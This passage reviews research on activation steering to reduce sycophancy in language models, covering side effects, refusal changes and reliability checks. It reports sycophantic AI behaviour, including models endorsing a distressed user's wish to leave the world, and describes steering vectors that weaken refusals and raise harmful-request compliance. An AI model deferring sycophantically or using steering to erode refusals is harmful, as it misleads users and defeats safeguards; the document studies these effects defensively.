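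The effect of steering was fairly predictable. Buchan measured sycophancy on each topic as the lower of the model's rates of agreement with the two sides. This measure correlated strongly with how much steering reduced agreement (r = 0.88), and predictions based on it also worked on 12 new topics (r = 0.84). Zoos were an exception. The model often agreed with both sides, but steering reduced its agreement by 24% instead of the predicted 72%.

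The loss of correct agreement is puzzling because the model represents the two kinds of agreement differently. A simple example shows how the loss can still happen. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 when the model is about to agree and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the agreement is deferential, −1 if it is factual, and 0 if the model is about to disagree. Sycophantic agreement is then (1, 1), factual agreement is (1, −1), and disagreement is (0, 0).

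A probe that reads the second number can tell the two kinds of agreement apart perfectly. But if half the agreeing examples are of each kind, their average is (1, 0), and the steering vector is

v = (0, 0) − (1, 0) = (−1, 0)

Adding v turns (1, 1) into (0, 1) and (1, −1) into (0, −1). Both lose their agreement because averaging has cancelled the second number, which distinguishes them, out of v. Buchan's measurements at layer 8 resemble this example. Buchan calls the difference between the two kinds of agreement "readable but not writable" because they vary along mostly different directions, but the steering vector lies about equally close to both.

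Choosing a better vector may not be enough, because any fixed vector shifts both kinds of agreement equally. Conditional steering could instead check the second number and apply the vector only when that number is positive.

The example doesn't explain why sycophantic agreement fell so much further than factual agreement. Buchan suggests that later computation might support factual agreement more strongly, so the same steering reduces it less. Another possibility is that individual attention heads distinguish the two clearly, but the residual stream blurs the distinction by adding the heads' outputs together. If so, steering the heads should be more specific than steering the residual stream.

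Genadi and colleagues' results give this second idea a little support. Some of the first answers in their test were wrong, so the user was right to doubt them. Judging from the reported accuracy figures, Gemma corrected 19 of these answers after the objection when unsteered and 29 when steered, while Llama corrected 20 and 18. A model that steering had only made more stubborn would have corrected far fewer. But correcting a wrong answer is a different test from agreeing with a true statement, and the numbers are again small.

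Kelkar and colleagues checked for the same side effect and found almost none. They gave Qwen eight true and eight false factual claims. The unsteered model gave the correct fact in all 16 cases, as did the model steered with CAA, Skeptic or Judge. When steered with Devil's Advocate, the model gave 13 correct answers and three unclear ones.

This is weaker evidence than Buchan's. If steering made the model fail on each true claim 14% of the time, it would still get all eight right in about 29% of such tests. OpenAI's Astra graded the replies knowing which vector had produced each one, and 99 of the 144 saved excerpts had reached the 500-character limit. The grading was also lenient, since a reply counted as correct if the right fact was visible, even if it opened by agreeing with a false claim. Buchan counted whether the model said yes or no, so a reply that disputed a true statement before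 confirming it would fail Buchan's test but count as correct here.

### One fault or several

Buchan's vector doesn't distinguish between kinds of agreement. A developer could instead label the examples by behaviour and build a separate vector for each. Vennemeyer and colleagues did this for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and exaggerated praise, using arithmetic problems and simple facts.

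In Qwen3-30B, the vectors for sycophantic and genuine agreement are almost identical in layers 2 to 10, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25, the similarity falls to about 0.07. The model seems to represent agreement in general first and distinguish the two kinds in later layers. The vector for praise points in a different direction from both throughout. Vennemeyer and colleagues found the same pattern in several other models, including Llama-3.1-8B.

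Steering with the three vectors appeared highly selective. The experiment measured by how many percentage points each vector changed the behaviour it targeted and the more affected of the other two behaviours, averaged over all layers.

| Model | Vector | Change in target | Largest change in another behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.63 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.67 | 0.40 |
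| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.34 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.09 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.55 | 2.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.75 | 7.89 |

The figures for the two kinds of agreement are less convincing than they look. Because the researchers kept only questions that the model could answer, the unsteered model almost never agreed with false claims and always agreed with true ones. They therefore increased sycophantic agreement from near zero and reduced genuine agreement from its maximum. A single vector for agreement in general could produce the same results. Adding it would raise only agreement with false claims, since the model already agreed with every true one, and subtracting it would lower only agreement with true claims, since the model almost never agreed with false ones. The main test is again one-sided, because it doesn't measure whether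 subtracting the vector for sycophantic agreement leaves genuine agreement unchanged, which a developer would want to know.

Other evidence still points to separate components. On TruthfulQA, where the unsteered model repeated the user's misinformation in 49.8% of its outputs, the vector for sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour 4.5 times as much as the others. In longer conversations where a user kept pressing a false belief, adding this vector made Qwen give in about a quarter of a turn earlier, while the vector for genuine agreement barely affected the timing. Neither vector changed the amount of praise. These effects are modest, and steering in the conversation test again made sycophancy worse instead of correcting it.

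The separation by layer may partly explain Buchan's result, because Buchan steered at layer 8 of 32, where Llama may carry mainly a general signal for agreement. But Buchan also found that steering at layer 16 reduced correct agreement, so steering at a later layer isn't a full solution. Labelling the two kinds of agreement separately, as Vennemeyer and colleagues did, probably matters as much as the choice of layer.

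Sycophantic agreement may itself need to be divided into types. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) compared giving in on facts with giving in on opinions. Before the user pushed back, the model had either corrected a false claim or taken a neutral position on a strongly held opinion. They built a mean-difference vector for each kind of sycophancy and tested each vector on both kinds.

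In Gemma-3-12B, the steering vectors for opinion sycophancy and factual sycophancy were very similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.84, and each worked about equally well on either kind of sycophancy. In Llama-3.1-8B, the similarity was −0.11. The opinion vector changed the rate of opinion sycophancy by up to 59 points, while the factual vector changed it by only 19.

On Llama, Baez and colleagues then compared one vector built from both kinds of example with two separate vectors, each with its own coefficient. They excluded settings at which too many replies were neither clearly sycophantic nor clearly firm. The combined vector reduced sycophancy to 11% on facts and 14% on opinions, while the separate vectors reduced it to 9% and 7%. Part of this advantage may come from the larger search, since two coefficients allow many more combinations. The combined vector still did well, and a developer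 might reasonably prefer to tune one coefficient.

Gemma's vectors were nearly identical, but its sycophancy rate still stayed between 63% and 82% at every steering strength tested. Buchan had a similar problem with Mistral-7B-Instruct, where steering reduced sycophantic agreement only from 96% to 85%. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports another failure.

A steering vector for agreement may not reduce flattery, so a developer correcting a fault like GPT-4o's would need separate examples and tests for praise.

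### Prompts and fine-tuning as alternatives

None of these studies includes a fine-tuned model in its main comparison. Only Genadi and colleagues tested a corrective prompt and steering on the same models and questions. Buchan compared different wordings of the question, and Pandey and colleagues tested prompts on models other than the one they steered. Kelkar, Nguyen, Vennemeyer, Baez and their colleagues compared steering only with the unsteered model or with other vectors.

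In Genadi and colleagues' test, the prompt did not reduce the share of correct answers that Gemma abandoned, and on Llama it reduced that share about half as much as steering did. Unlike steering, the prompt made first answers more accurate, by about 10 points on Gemma and 7 on Llama. As a result, Llama's accuracy after the objection was almost the same with the prompt (48.2%) as with steering (49.3%). The prompt reduced Llama's sycophancy slightly more than steering did on MMLU, while steering reduced it more on ARC. The researchers tried only one short prompt, so a more carefully written one might have done better.

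Pandey and colleagues wrote a different prompt for each of 12 models, aimed at that model's most common mistakes. A model susceptible to emotional framing, for example, might get an instruction to ignore the user's feelings and attend only to logic. With these prompts, accuracy on 75 difficult items fell from 93.33% to 61.33% for Gemma 2 27B and from 88.00% to 78.67% for Llama 3.1 8B. It stayed the same for GPT-4o and Mistral 7B, and Mixtral got one more item right.

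The paper concludes that prompting is brittle and that steering is more promising. The results show that a corrective prompt can backfire badly, but they don't show that steering is better. The steered model, Qwen 2.5 7B, wasn't among the 12 models tested with prompting, and each of those was tested with only one corrective prompt. An instruction to disregard feelings may also be a poor choice for questions about divorce and burnout, where the better reply is often both kind and honest.

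In Buchan's experiment, rewording the prompt reduced sycophancy slightly more than steering did, and neutral wording kept agreement with correct facts much higher. When the model played a casual friend who should give a "genuine opinion, not a balanced analysis", it agreed with 93% of the statements on sycophantic topics. It agreed with 5% when asked the same questions neutrally, and with 2% when the prompt described it as an expert giving an honest assessment. With the neutral wording, agreement with correct facts stayed at 100%. Steering the model at α = 2 under the casual prompt lowered agreement on sycophantic topics to 9%, but agreement with correct facts was only 72%.

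Developers couldn't copy this solution directly, because the casual wording was in the user's message, which they don't control. The practical equivalent would be a system prompt that asks for candour while the user still asks for a friendly chat, but Buchan didn't test one. The experiment does show that much of this sycophancy came from the wording of the request, and a prompt has a fair chance of correcting that kind of cause.

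The lack of a comparison with fine-tuning matters most for cases where the user is right and the model should agree. Training examples can show a model agreeing with users when they are right and not when they are wrong, so fine-tuning could in principle teach the distinction that Buchan's vector did not capture.

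## Side effects on capability and safety

Buchan found that steering reduced agreement with true statements, a side effect closely related to the fault being corrected. Steering can also damage abilities unrelated to agreement, such as arithmetic, fluent writing or refusing dangerous requests.

### Dose and damage

Part of the damage comes from overlap between directions. A model represents far more concepts than an activation has numbers, so the directions for these concepts can't all be at right angles to each other. Suppose later layers use a direction u, of length 1, to keep track of something unrelated to sycophancy. Adding αv changes the reading along u by

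α(v · u)

If v has length 10 and its cosine similarity with u is 0.1, then v · u = 1. The reading changes by 0.5 at α = 0.5 and by 4 at α = 4, so an overlap that is harmless at a low coefficient may do a lot of harm at a high one.

The length of the steering vector matters too, whatever its direction. Attention and the MLP each rescale their input, so a long steering vector reduces the weight of the activation's original content. Suppose the activation h has length 10 and the steering vector αv is at right angles to it. If αv has length 5, the sum has length 11.2, and after rescaling the original content keeps 89% of its weight. If αv has length 10, the original content keeps 71%, and at length 20 it keeps 45%. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) reports that a steering vector often had to be about as long as the activation itself, or longer.

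Xu and colleagues attribute lost utility to activations drifting away from their natural values. This drift can also grow over a reply as the effect of steering accumulates across tokens. Steering makes the model's usual word choices less likely, and according to *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), the model may then repeat itself. In experiments on toxicity, fear and sadness, repetition and perplexity (a measure of how unlikely a text is under a language model) both rose sharply at higher steering coefficients.

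At very high strengths, steering makes the output incoherent. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tested harmful requests on Qwen3.5-27B with layers 0 to 15 steered. At a strength of 3, one reply began with the same marker repeated four times. Such a reply contains nothing harmful, so a test that counts only harmful replies would record the breakdown as an improvement in safety.

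The damage grows faster with some steering methods than with others. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares uniform steering with two alternatives on Qwen3.6-27B. As the coefficient rose, uniform steering distorted the activations more and the text became less coherent, while the distortion from the alternatives stayed comparatively flat. The generative meta-model learns what natural activations look like and moves steered ones back towards them. This improved the balance between concept and fluency in a Llama 8B base model. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes the usual way of choosing a coefficient as ad hoc tuning.

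### Looking for a tolerable range

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early test of how strongly a commercial model could be steered before it lost capability. The researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 SAE features related to social bias and political ideology, each at nine strengths between −20 and 20, and measured accuracy on two knowledge tests, MMLU and PubMedQA. Between −5 and 5, steering reduced accuracy only slightly. Outside that range accuracy fell sharply, in some cases until the model was unusable. The range was the same for all 29 features, which surprised the researchers and suggests that the loss of accuracy depended more on the strength of the steering than on which feature was steered.

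Steering had unintended effects even within the range. Raising a feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 increased measured gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%. Turning up a feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while turning up a feature about immigration raised it by only 3.9%. Anthropic concluded that the text that activates a feature is a poor guide to the effects of turning it up.

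Some unexpected effects were helpful. Steering with a feature for considering multiple perspectives reduced bias scores in all nine categories of BBQ, a test of social bias, without lowering accuracy on that test. But the study covered 29 features out of millions and estimated accuracy from ten sampled answers per question, so it can't show how common helpful or harmful side effects are.

*The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* also concerns social bias, and its results are more worrying for anyone correcting a deployed chatbot, because deployed chatbots are fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotypes as intended in pretrained models, but in fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs. Overall scores did not show the difference.

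Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, replaces the search for a single safe range with a budget. The experiment covers four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, one of them sycophancy. Raj built CAA vectors and chose each layer by its effect on the behaviour alone. Raj then looked for the most effective coefficient that kept losses within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on MMLU, on ARC-Challenge (science questions) and on HellaSwag (common sense). The rule uses the pessimistic end of the uncertainty range:

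lowest of the three lower confidence bounds on the change in accuracy ≥ −budget

If accuracy falls by 1 point and the lower bound is −2.4 points, the coefficient breaks a 1-point budget but fits a 3-point one.

Raj then froze every choice and repeated the measurements on new questions. The changes in behaviour carried over, with a rank correlation of 0.945 between the two sets of questions. The limits on lost ability held less often. With a 1-point limit, only 37.5% of the corrections still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit. The share was 72.7% with a 3-point limit and 76.8% with a 5-point limit.

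The 37.5% figure probably makes steering look worse than it is, because a 1-point budget is very hard to confirm with 1,500 questions. If steering changed 7% of the answers, half for the better and half for the worse, average accuracy would stay the same, but the lower confidence bound would still be more than 1 point below zero. Selection also contributes to the figure, since some of the chosen coefficients will have passed the first time by luck.

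Raj also tested abilities that the budget did not cover, including solving arithmetic word problems and predicting ordinary text. Some corrections that stayed within the budget still damaged these abilities.

### How far the effects spread

Tests of knowledge and reasoning don't measure whether a model has become wordier or more hesitant. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured 67 behaviours, from brevity to the detection of harmful intent, in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. About 50 of the steering vectors in each model reliably changed their target behaviour. The researchers applied each of these vectors at five strengths, all low enough to keep the text coherent, and a judge model rated every reply from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. They defined the side effect of steering one behaviour on another as the slope of the line relating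 the second behaviour's rating to the steering strength.

Steering one behaviour significantly changed 22 to 33 others on average, with significant effects in 33% to 50% of the pairs of steered and measured behaviours. Across the full range of steering strengths, a typical effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the rating scale, compared with about 0.007 for random vectors. Most side effects are therefore real but small, though the strongest tenth exceeded 0.75 points on the two larger models.

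A single trade-off between elaborate and terse replies accounted for about 64% of the variation. Steering against flattery might well also make the model explain less, or more, than before.

The side effects between two behaviours can also have opposite signs, depending on which one is steered. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had opposite signs. The cosine similarity between two vectors is the same whichever one the developer applies, so it can't predict these cases. The best similarity measure that Ong and colleagues tried explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

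A more successful method estimates how later layers transform a vector and then uses probes to read the result. Without any steering, it correctly predicted in 68% to 78% of cases whether major side effects would strengthen or weaken a behaviour. A developer could use these predictions to decide what to test first, but would still have to run the tests.

### The Assistant Axis experiment

The best evidence that steering can have few side effects comes from Lu and colleagues, who studied a broader problem than sycophancy: why models sometimes leave their usual helpful character mid-conversation, and how to prevent it.

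They took the average activations for their 275 roles in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and used PCA to find the main way the roles differ. In all three models, the first component ran from fantastical characters such as a bard or a ghost to sober ones such as a reviewer or a consultant. The roles' positions along it were similar across the models, with correlations above 0.92. Each model's normal replies lay within 3% of the full range from the sober end, but much nearer the middle on the other leading components. The Assistant Axis points in a similar direction to the first component.

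Lu and colleagues studied when models drift along the axis by having other models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The models mostly stayed near their usual character when helping with coding and writing, but drifted steadily away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. This happened with all three models tested, regardless of which of three other models played the user.

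The content of the user's latest message mattered most. It predicted fairly well where the next reply would fall on the axis (R² between 0.53 and 0.77), but it poorly predicted how far the model had moved since its previous reply (R² of 0.10). The messages that caused drift included emotional disclosures, demands that the model reflect on its own nature, and requests to write in a particular voice.

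The further a model had drifted from its usual Assistant character after one message, the more often it answered a harmful question in the next, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. The role also mattered, since a model playing a demon gave more harmful answers than one playing an angel, even though the two roles are about equally far from the Assistant.

Lu and colleagues used activation capping as the correction, with the floor set at the 25th percentile of the recorded projections. They applied it to layers 46 to 53 in Qwen and 56 to 71 in Llama.

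Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% on 1,100 test prompts that combine a harmful request with an instruction to play a character likely to go along with it. Scores stayed roughly the same on 541 problems from IFEval (following instructions), 1,400 from MMLU Pro (general knowledge), 1,000 from GSM8k (mathematics) and 171 from EQ-Bench (emotional intelligence). Some settings raised a few scores slightly.

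The 60% reduction is relative. Without capping, the role-play prompts produced harmful replies in 65.3% to 88.5% of cases, depending on the model, so a 60% cut would leave 26% to 35%. That is still far above the rate for the same questions without the role-play, which was at most 4.5%.

Lu and colleagues also replayed whole conversations with capping on. In one, a user who believed they were awakening an AI mentioned that their family was worried. Uncapped, Qwen answered "You're not losing touch with reality." With capping, it responded more cautiously and encouraged healthier behaviour. In another, uncapped Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, while the capped model recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people. These conversations resemble the complaints about GPT-4o more closely than most sycophancy tests do. However, there are only a handful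 of them, the user's messages were fixed in advance, and Lu and colleagues used them to confirm their choice of settings.

The experiment's main weakness is that Lu and colleagues chose the settings using the same prompts and tests as the reported results. They tried four floors, three widths and a range of depths, added up the changes on the four tests, and took the settings with the best balance between safety and ability. Luck is unlikely to explain much of a 60% reduction. The claim about ability is easier to doubt, because a loss of a point or two on 1,000 problems could be mistaken for chance, and adding up the four changes lets a gain on one test hide a loss on another.

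The search also could not avoid damage that its measures missed. An obvious candidate is damage to role-play that people want. A request for an authorial voice moves a model away from the Assistant, so capping works against the kind of writing a novelist might ask for. None of the four tests covers fiction, programming, needless refusals or agreement with true statements. Lu and colleagues tested only open models without reasoning (they switched off Qwen's thinking mode), and they did not compare capping with a system prompt or a fine-tuned model.

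Even capping probably makes small changes to many ordinary tokens, because the floor is so close to the average for normal replies.

### Effects on refusals

The Assistant Axis points towards a character that refuses harmful requests. A vector for another trait may unintentionally point the opposite way. Li, Fastowski and colleagues tested this in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026). They built CAA vectors for nine traits, including sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, in six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They measured how often the steered models complied with harmful requests, some plain and some worded to overcome a refusal.

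Steering usually changed the rate of compliance with plain requests by less than 15 percentage points. On the other requests, several vectors raised compliance by more than 30 points and one by 57, while some lowered it by as much as 50. The larger Qwen models complied less often without steering, but steering changed their compliance more. A trait's name did not reliably indicate how steering towards it would affect refusals. For example, steering towards self-awareness weakened refusals, and steering towards cooperating with other AIs strengthened them.

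Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to overlap between steering vectors and a model's refusal direction, which is its average activation on harmful requests minus its average on harmless ones. A steering vector with negative cosine similarity to this direction pushes against refusal, and one with positive similarity strengthens it. In one set of tests, the similarity explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors in five of the six models and almost none in the smallest. The tests used only a few vectors per model, though, so one or two extreme ones could strongly influence the fit.

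The sycophancy vector pointed against refusal. A developer who wants less sycophancy would apply it with a negative coefficient, and reversing the sign roughly reversed the effects. Correcting sycophancy this way may therefore make a model refuse more requests, possibly including harmless ones. In the Qwen models, a different vector that was aligned with refusal sharply increased refusals of harmless requests. Buchan suggests that a side effect on refusal might explain some of the lost agreement with facts, but did not test this.

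Ordinary ability tests could easily miss a change in refusals. Steering lowered Llama 2 7B's MMLU score by 3.6 to 8.5 points at every setting Li and colleagues list, so their description of scores on MMLU and TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, as virtually unchanged is generous for that model. Some of the other stable scores are uninformative. Gemma 7B scored 22% on four-option questions before steering, about what guessing would give, so its score had little room to fall. Each of the four Qwen models had the same TriviaQA score, to a tenth of a point, with every vector and strength, so the steering may not have been active when they answered that test.

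An obvious remedy is to remove the overlap from the vector before using it:

v′ = v − (v · r)r

where r is the refusal direction with length 1. If v = (3, −1) and r = (0, 1), then v · r = −1 and v′ = (3, 0), which no longer pushes against r. Li and colleagues found that this typically reduced the effect on compliance by only 15% to 25%. They suggest that refusal depends on more than one direction, and that later layers may rebuild what the subtraction removed.

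Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, went on to use training to search for a direction whose removal would restore refusals without weakening the vector's intended effect or adding false refusals. They tested this on vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness. The table gives the average share of harmful requests that succeeded.

| Condition | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
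|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original steering vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Some cases were much worse than the averages. In the worst one on Llama, steering raised the attack success rate to 51.2%, and removing the refusal direction made no difference. The learned correction reduced it to 8.3%, compared with 4.7% in the worst case without steering. These are good results, and the correction also worked against kinds of attack that Li and Kasneci had left out of its training. But it adds a training step to a technique that is attractive partly because it doesn't need one, and they did not test it on sycophancy.

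Researchers disagree about whether overlap with the refusal direction predicts a vector's effect on refusals. Li and colleagues found a strong relationship in Qwen2.5 7B, but Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between a vector's similarity to the refusal direction and its measured effect on refusal. Both groups tested Qwen2.5 7B, so the choice of model can't fully explain the disagreement. However, Ong and colleagues used many more vectors, and rated refusal on borderline and everyday requests instead of counting successful attacks. A strong negative similarity is probably a good reason to worry about a vector, but a similarity near zero is no evidence that it is safe.

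### Side effects of prompts and fine-tuning

Prompting usually harms text quality less than steering does. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), coherence averaged 49.3 under steering and about 88 under prompting, and steered replies were more often repetitive or irrelevant. The steering average covers all trials and may include strengths that a developer would have rejected. In the same paper, steering was at least as effective as prompting for personality traits but much worse for imitating public figures. *Mind the Coherence Gap*, which tests Goodfire's automatic feature-steering tool against prompts, also found that coherence was the tool's weak point.

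Prompting has a less clear advantage when it comes to effects on other behaviour. In a preliminary comparison on questions about abortion and immigration, Anthropic found that prompts were about as specific as feature steering, meaning they also had off-target effects.

Fine-tuning can also have serious side effects. GPT-4o's sycophancy was a side effect of training changes that each looked beneficial. But Lu and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Anthropic did not run their steering tests on a fine-tuned correction, so a developer choosing between steering and LoRA would need to compare the two on their own model.

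### Checks before release

Goyal and Daumé, who study steering meant to reduce needless refusals, divide specificity into three parts. General specificity means that fluency and unrelated abilities survive. Control specificity means that related behaviour survives, and robustness means that it still does when conditions change. Together with the experiments above, this suggests a fairly definite set of checks for a sycophancy correction:

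- Fix the vector, layer, coefficient and any system prompt, then test on questions that played no part in choosing them. If the correction fails and the developer adjusts it, the next test needs new questions.
- Set a limit on lost ability in advance and apply it to each test separately, using the lower confidence bound. Include abilities that nobody used for tuning, such as programming or fiction.
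- Read long replies at the strength that users will get, and count broken or repetitive ones separately. Otherwise a reply that says nothing may count as candid or safe.
- Test agreement with true statements as well as false ones, and check whether the model still corrects its own mistakes. Compare the length and warmth of its replies with those of the unsteered model.
- Test refusals in both directions, with harmful requests that the model should refuse and harmless ones that merely sound dangerous. Include attempts to overcome refusal, because the largest changes appeared there. The sample has to be large, since even 100 harmful requests without a single failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 3%.
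- Run the same checks on the best available prompt and, where possible, on a fine-tuned version of the model.

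## Reliability across inputs, models and conversations

A correction can pass all these checks on average and still fail on many individual requests. It can also stop working when someone changes the system prompt, when a conversation gets long, or when the developer updates the model.

### Variation between inputs

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured this variation at a time when most papers reported only averages. They built CAA vectors for 40 multiple-choice datasets, one of them on sycophancy, in Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. For each question they recorded

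m = logit(intended answer) − logit(other answer)

at seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5. (A logit is the raw score that a model gives a token before it computes probabilities.) They then fitted a straight line to m and called its slope the steerability of that question. If three questions have slopes of 3, 1 and −1, the average is 1, which looks like success, but the vector moves the third answer the wrong way.

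The slopes varied widely within every dataset, and in several datasets almost half were negative. A negative slope means that stronger steering has the opposite of the intended effect on that question, though it doesn't always change which answer the model picks.

The answer format caused part of this variation. Some vectors worked better when the intended answer was (A), others when it was (B), and many worked better when it was "Yes". Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters and words in the training examples, but this did not solve the problem. The bias may matter less in ordinary conversation, which has no answer letters. In many datasets, however, most of the variation remained unexplained.

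A developer would want some variation in a vector's effect across inputs. Buchan's vector, for example, reduced agreement most on the topics where the model deferred most. Tan and colleagues' slopes don't distinguish this useful variation from failure, except where a slope is negative, which indicates failure.

Later work helps explain why some behaviours seem impossible to steer. Tan and colleagues had repeated their search over layers for the worst datasets and found no better layer. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) instead varied the token they took the activations from. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 512 concepts, such as a fear of marriage or a particular mood. Llama's chat format ends every prompt with the same four tokens, and the success rate depended heavily on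 which of the four they used. It averaged 26.6% with the word "assistant" and 61.3% with the marker just before it. The best token also depended on the type of concept, as that marker was by far the best of the four for fears (74.5%) but the worst for moods (72.5%, against 99.0% for the best).

Choosing the token at each layer that attended most to the words describing the concept raised the average success rate to 78.2%. Changing the training labels and the choice of layers as well raised it to about 95%. A failed vector is therefore weak evidence that a behaviour can't be steered. However, these are success rates for concepts, and steering can still fail on particular requests even when the concept counts as a success.

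*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) proposes a score for predicting whether a mean-difference vector is likely to work. The score measures how closely a concept's representation lines up with the model's output. Across 24 pairs of opposing concepts, its correlation with the largest steering effect was between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models. This score too predicts success by concept, so it could help a developer avoid some wasted tuning but would not identify the users for whom a correction fails.

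### Other prompts and tasks

Companies that build on a model write their own system prompts, and users add further instructions. Tan and colleagues tested steering vectors under prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, such as "You are a sycophant." Vectors that worked well under the ordinary prompt tended to work well under these prompts too, with a rank correlation of 0.89 on Llama and 0.69 on Qwen. But on average, vectors worked less well under these prompts than under the ordinary one, particularly on Qwen.

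A steering vector carried over better from one prompt to another when the model behaved similarly under both before steering, although the relationship was weak. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a thesis, summarises the finding as vectors generalising best where the model already shows the target behaviour. This is a drawback for correcting models, because correction matters most where the target behaviour is missing.

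Steering vectors can lose more of their effect when the task changes. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) covers 36 vectors built from prompts that ask for a style or trait. The traits became significantly weaker when the researchers used the vectors for writing summaries and emails. Traits that affect the structure and style of a whole text were the easiest to steer. Combining up to four vectors weakened the traits and made the text less coherent, whichever method the researchers used to combine them.

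Steering for honesty seems to transfer better across tasks. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, steering with a single honesty direction also raised scores on MASK, a separate honesty benchmark, and suppressed deception among agents playing the game *Among Us*. A correction for sycophancy might transfer more like honesty than like a writing style, but developers should still test it on users' actual tasks.

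### A direction that failed its controls

In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil ask whether models have a direction for giving in to objections. They put trivia questions to Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, then objected to each answer with simple doubt, a claim of expertise, an emotional appeal, or a report that everyone else disagreed. When the first answer was correct, the models switched to a wrong one in 41.8% and 43.1% of cases.

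The researchers then looked for a difference in the residual stream just before the second answer. Their protocol has six steps:

1. Judge the final answer. A judge model records whether the tested model kept its answer, switched to a wrong one, or dropped its answer without choosing another. Only the first two outcomes go into the direction. Simply searching for the correct words fails, because "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus" contains "Mars". Such a search underestimated giving way by about 18 points on Qwen and 24 on Llama.
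2. Compare replies to the same question. For each question with both outcomes, subtract the average activation for kept answers from the average for switched ones, then average these differences across questions. This stops the direction from encoding the topic.
3. Score new questions only. Leave out one question, build the direction from the rest, and use it to predict the outcomes for the missing question. Repeat for every question.
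4. Shuffle the labels. Reassign the outcomes at random within each question and repeat the whole procedure 20 times. A real direction should beat the average shuffled result by more than two standard deviations.
5. Look for a direction that certainly exists. Here, the same procedure had to distinguish prompts with an objection from prompts without one.
6. Set the pass mark in advance. The researchers required an AUC of at least 0.70 as well as a result above the shuffled threshold. Only a direction that passed would go on to a steering test, on a separate half of the questions.

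| AUC (0.5 is chance) | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| On the examples that built the direction | 0.623 | 0.708 |
| On new questions, at the best layer | 0.582 | 0.548 |
| Threshold from shuffled labels | 0.574 | 0.581 |
| Presence of an objection, on new questions | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Neither model passed, so the researchers did no steering. In an early trial on Qwen, with 52 conversations about 13 questions, the direction scored 0.81 on the examples used to compute it and 0.53 on new questions. Testing only on the original examples could easily have misled the researchers. The average that defines the direction includes each of those examples, so each activation is partly compared with itself. With 1,536 numbers per activation and only 52 examples, this overlap is enough to make meaningless labels look predictable.

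The result is good evidence against a strong direction at that token in these two models, but weaker evidence about whether steering could work. Prediction and steering can each succeed without the other, although Aamir and Bin Adil treat prediction as a prerequisite for steering. Genadi and colleagues' residual-stream probe was almost perfectly accurate but steered poorly. Conversely, a vector for skepticism might make a model firmer on every question without predicting where it would otherwise have given way. Aamir and Bin Adil also read only the last token of the prompt, and Davarmanesh and colleagues found that the choice of token can matter a great deal.

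The large reductions that Nguyen and colleagues reported need repeating under these conditions more than the other earlier positive results do, because their experiment lacked random vectors and fully separate test questions.

Simple doubt, such as "Are you sure?", was the most effective objection on Qwen, where it changed 49.7% of correct answers, compared with 37.7% for the emotional appeal. On Llama, simple doubt changed 37.8% and the emotional appeal 52.4%. A developer who tests a correction only with simple doubt could therefore miss the kind of pressure that affects the model most.

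### Model size

Most of the sycophancy experiments used models far smaller than those behind popular chatbots, so it matters whether steering gets easier or harder as models get larger. In *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, published in *Science* in February 2026, researchers steered open models, including Llama and DeepSeek, towards the same 512 concepts that Davarmanesh and colleagues used. They concluded that "newer and larger LLMs were more steerable", as quoted in UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*. They could not test closed commercial models.

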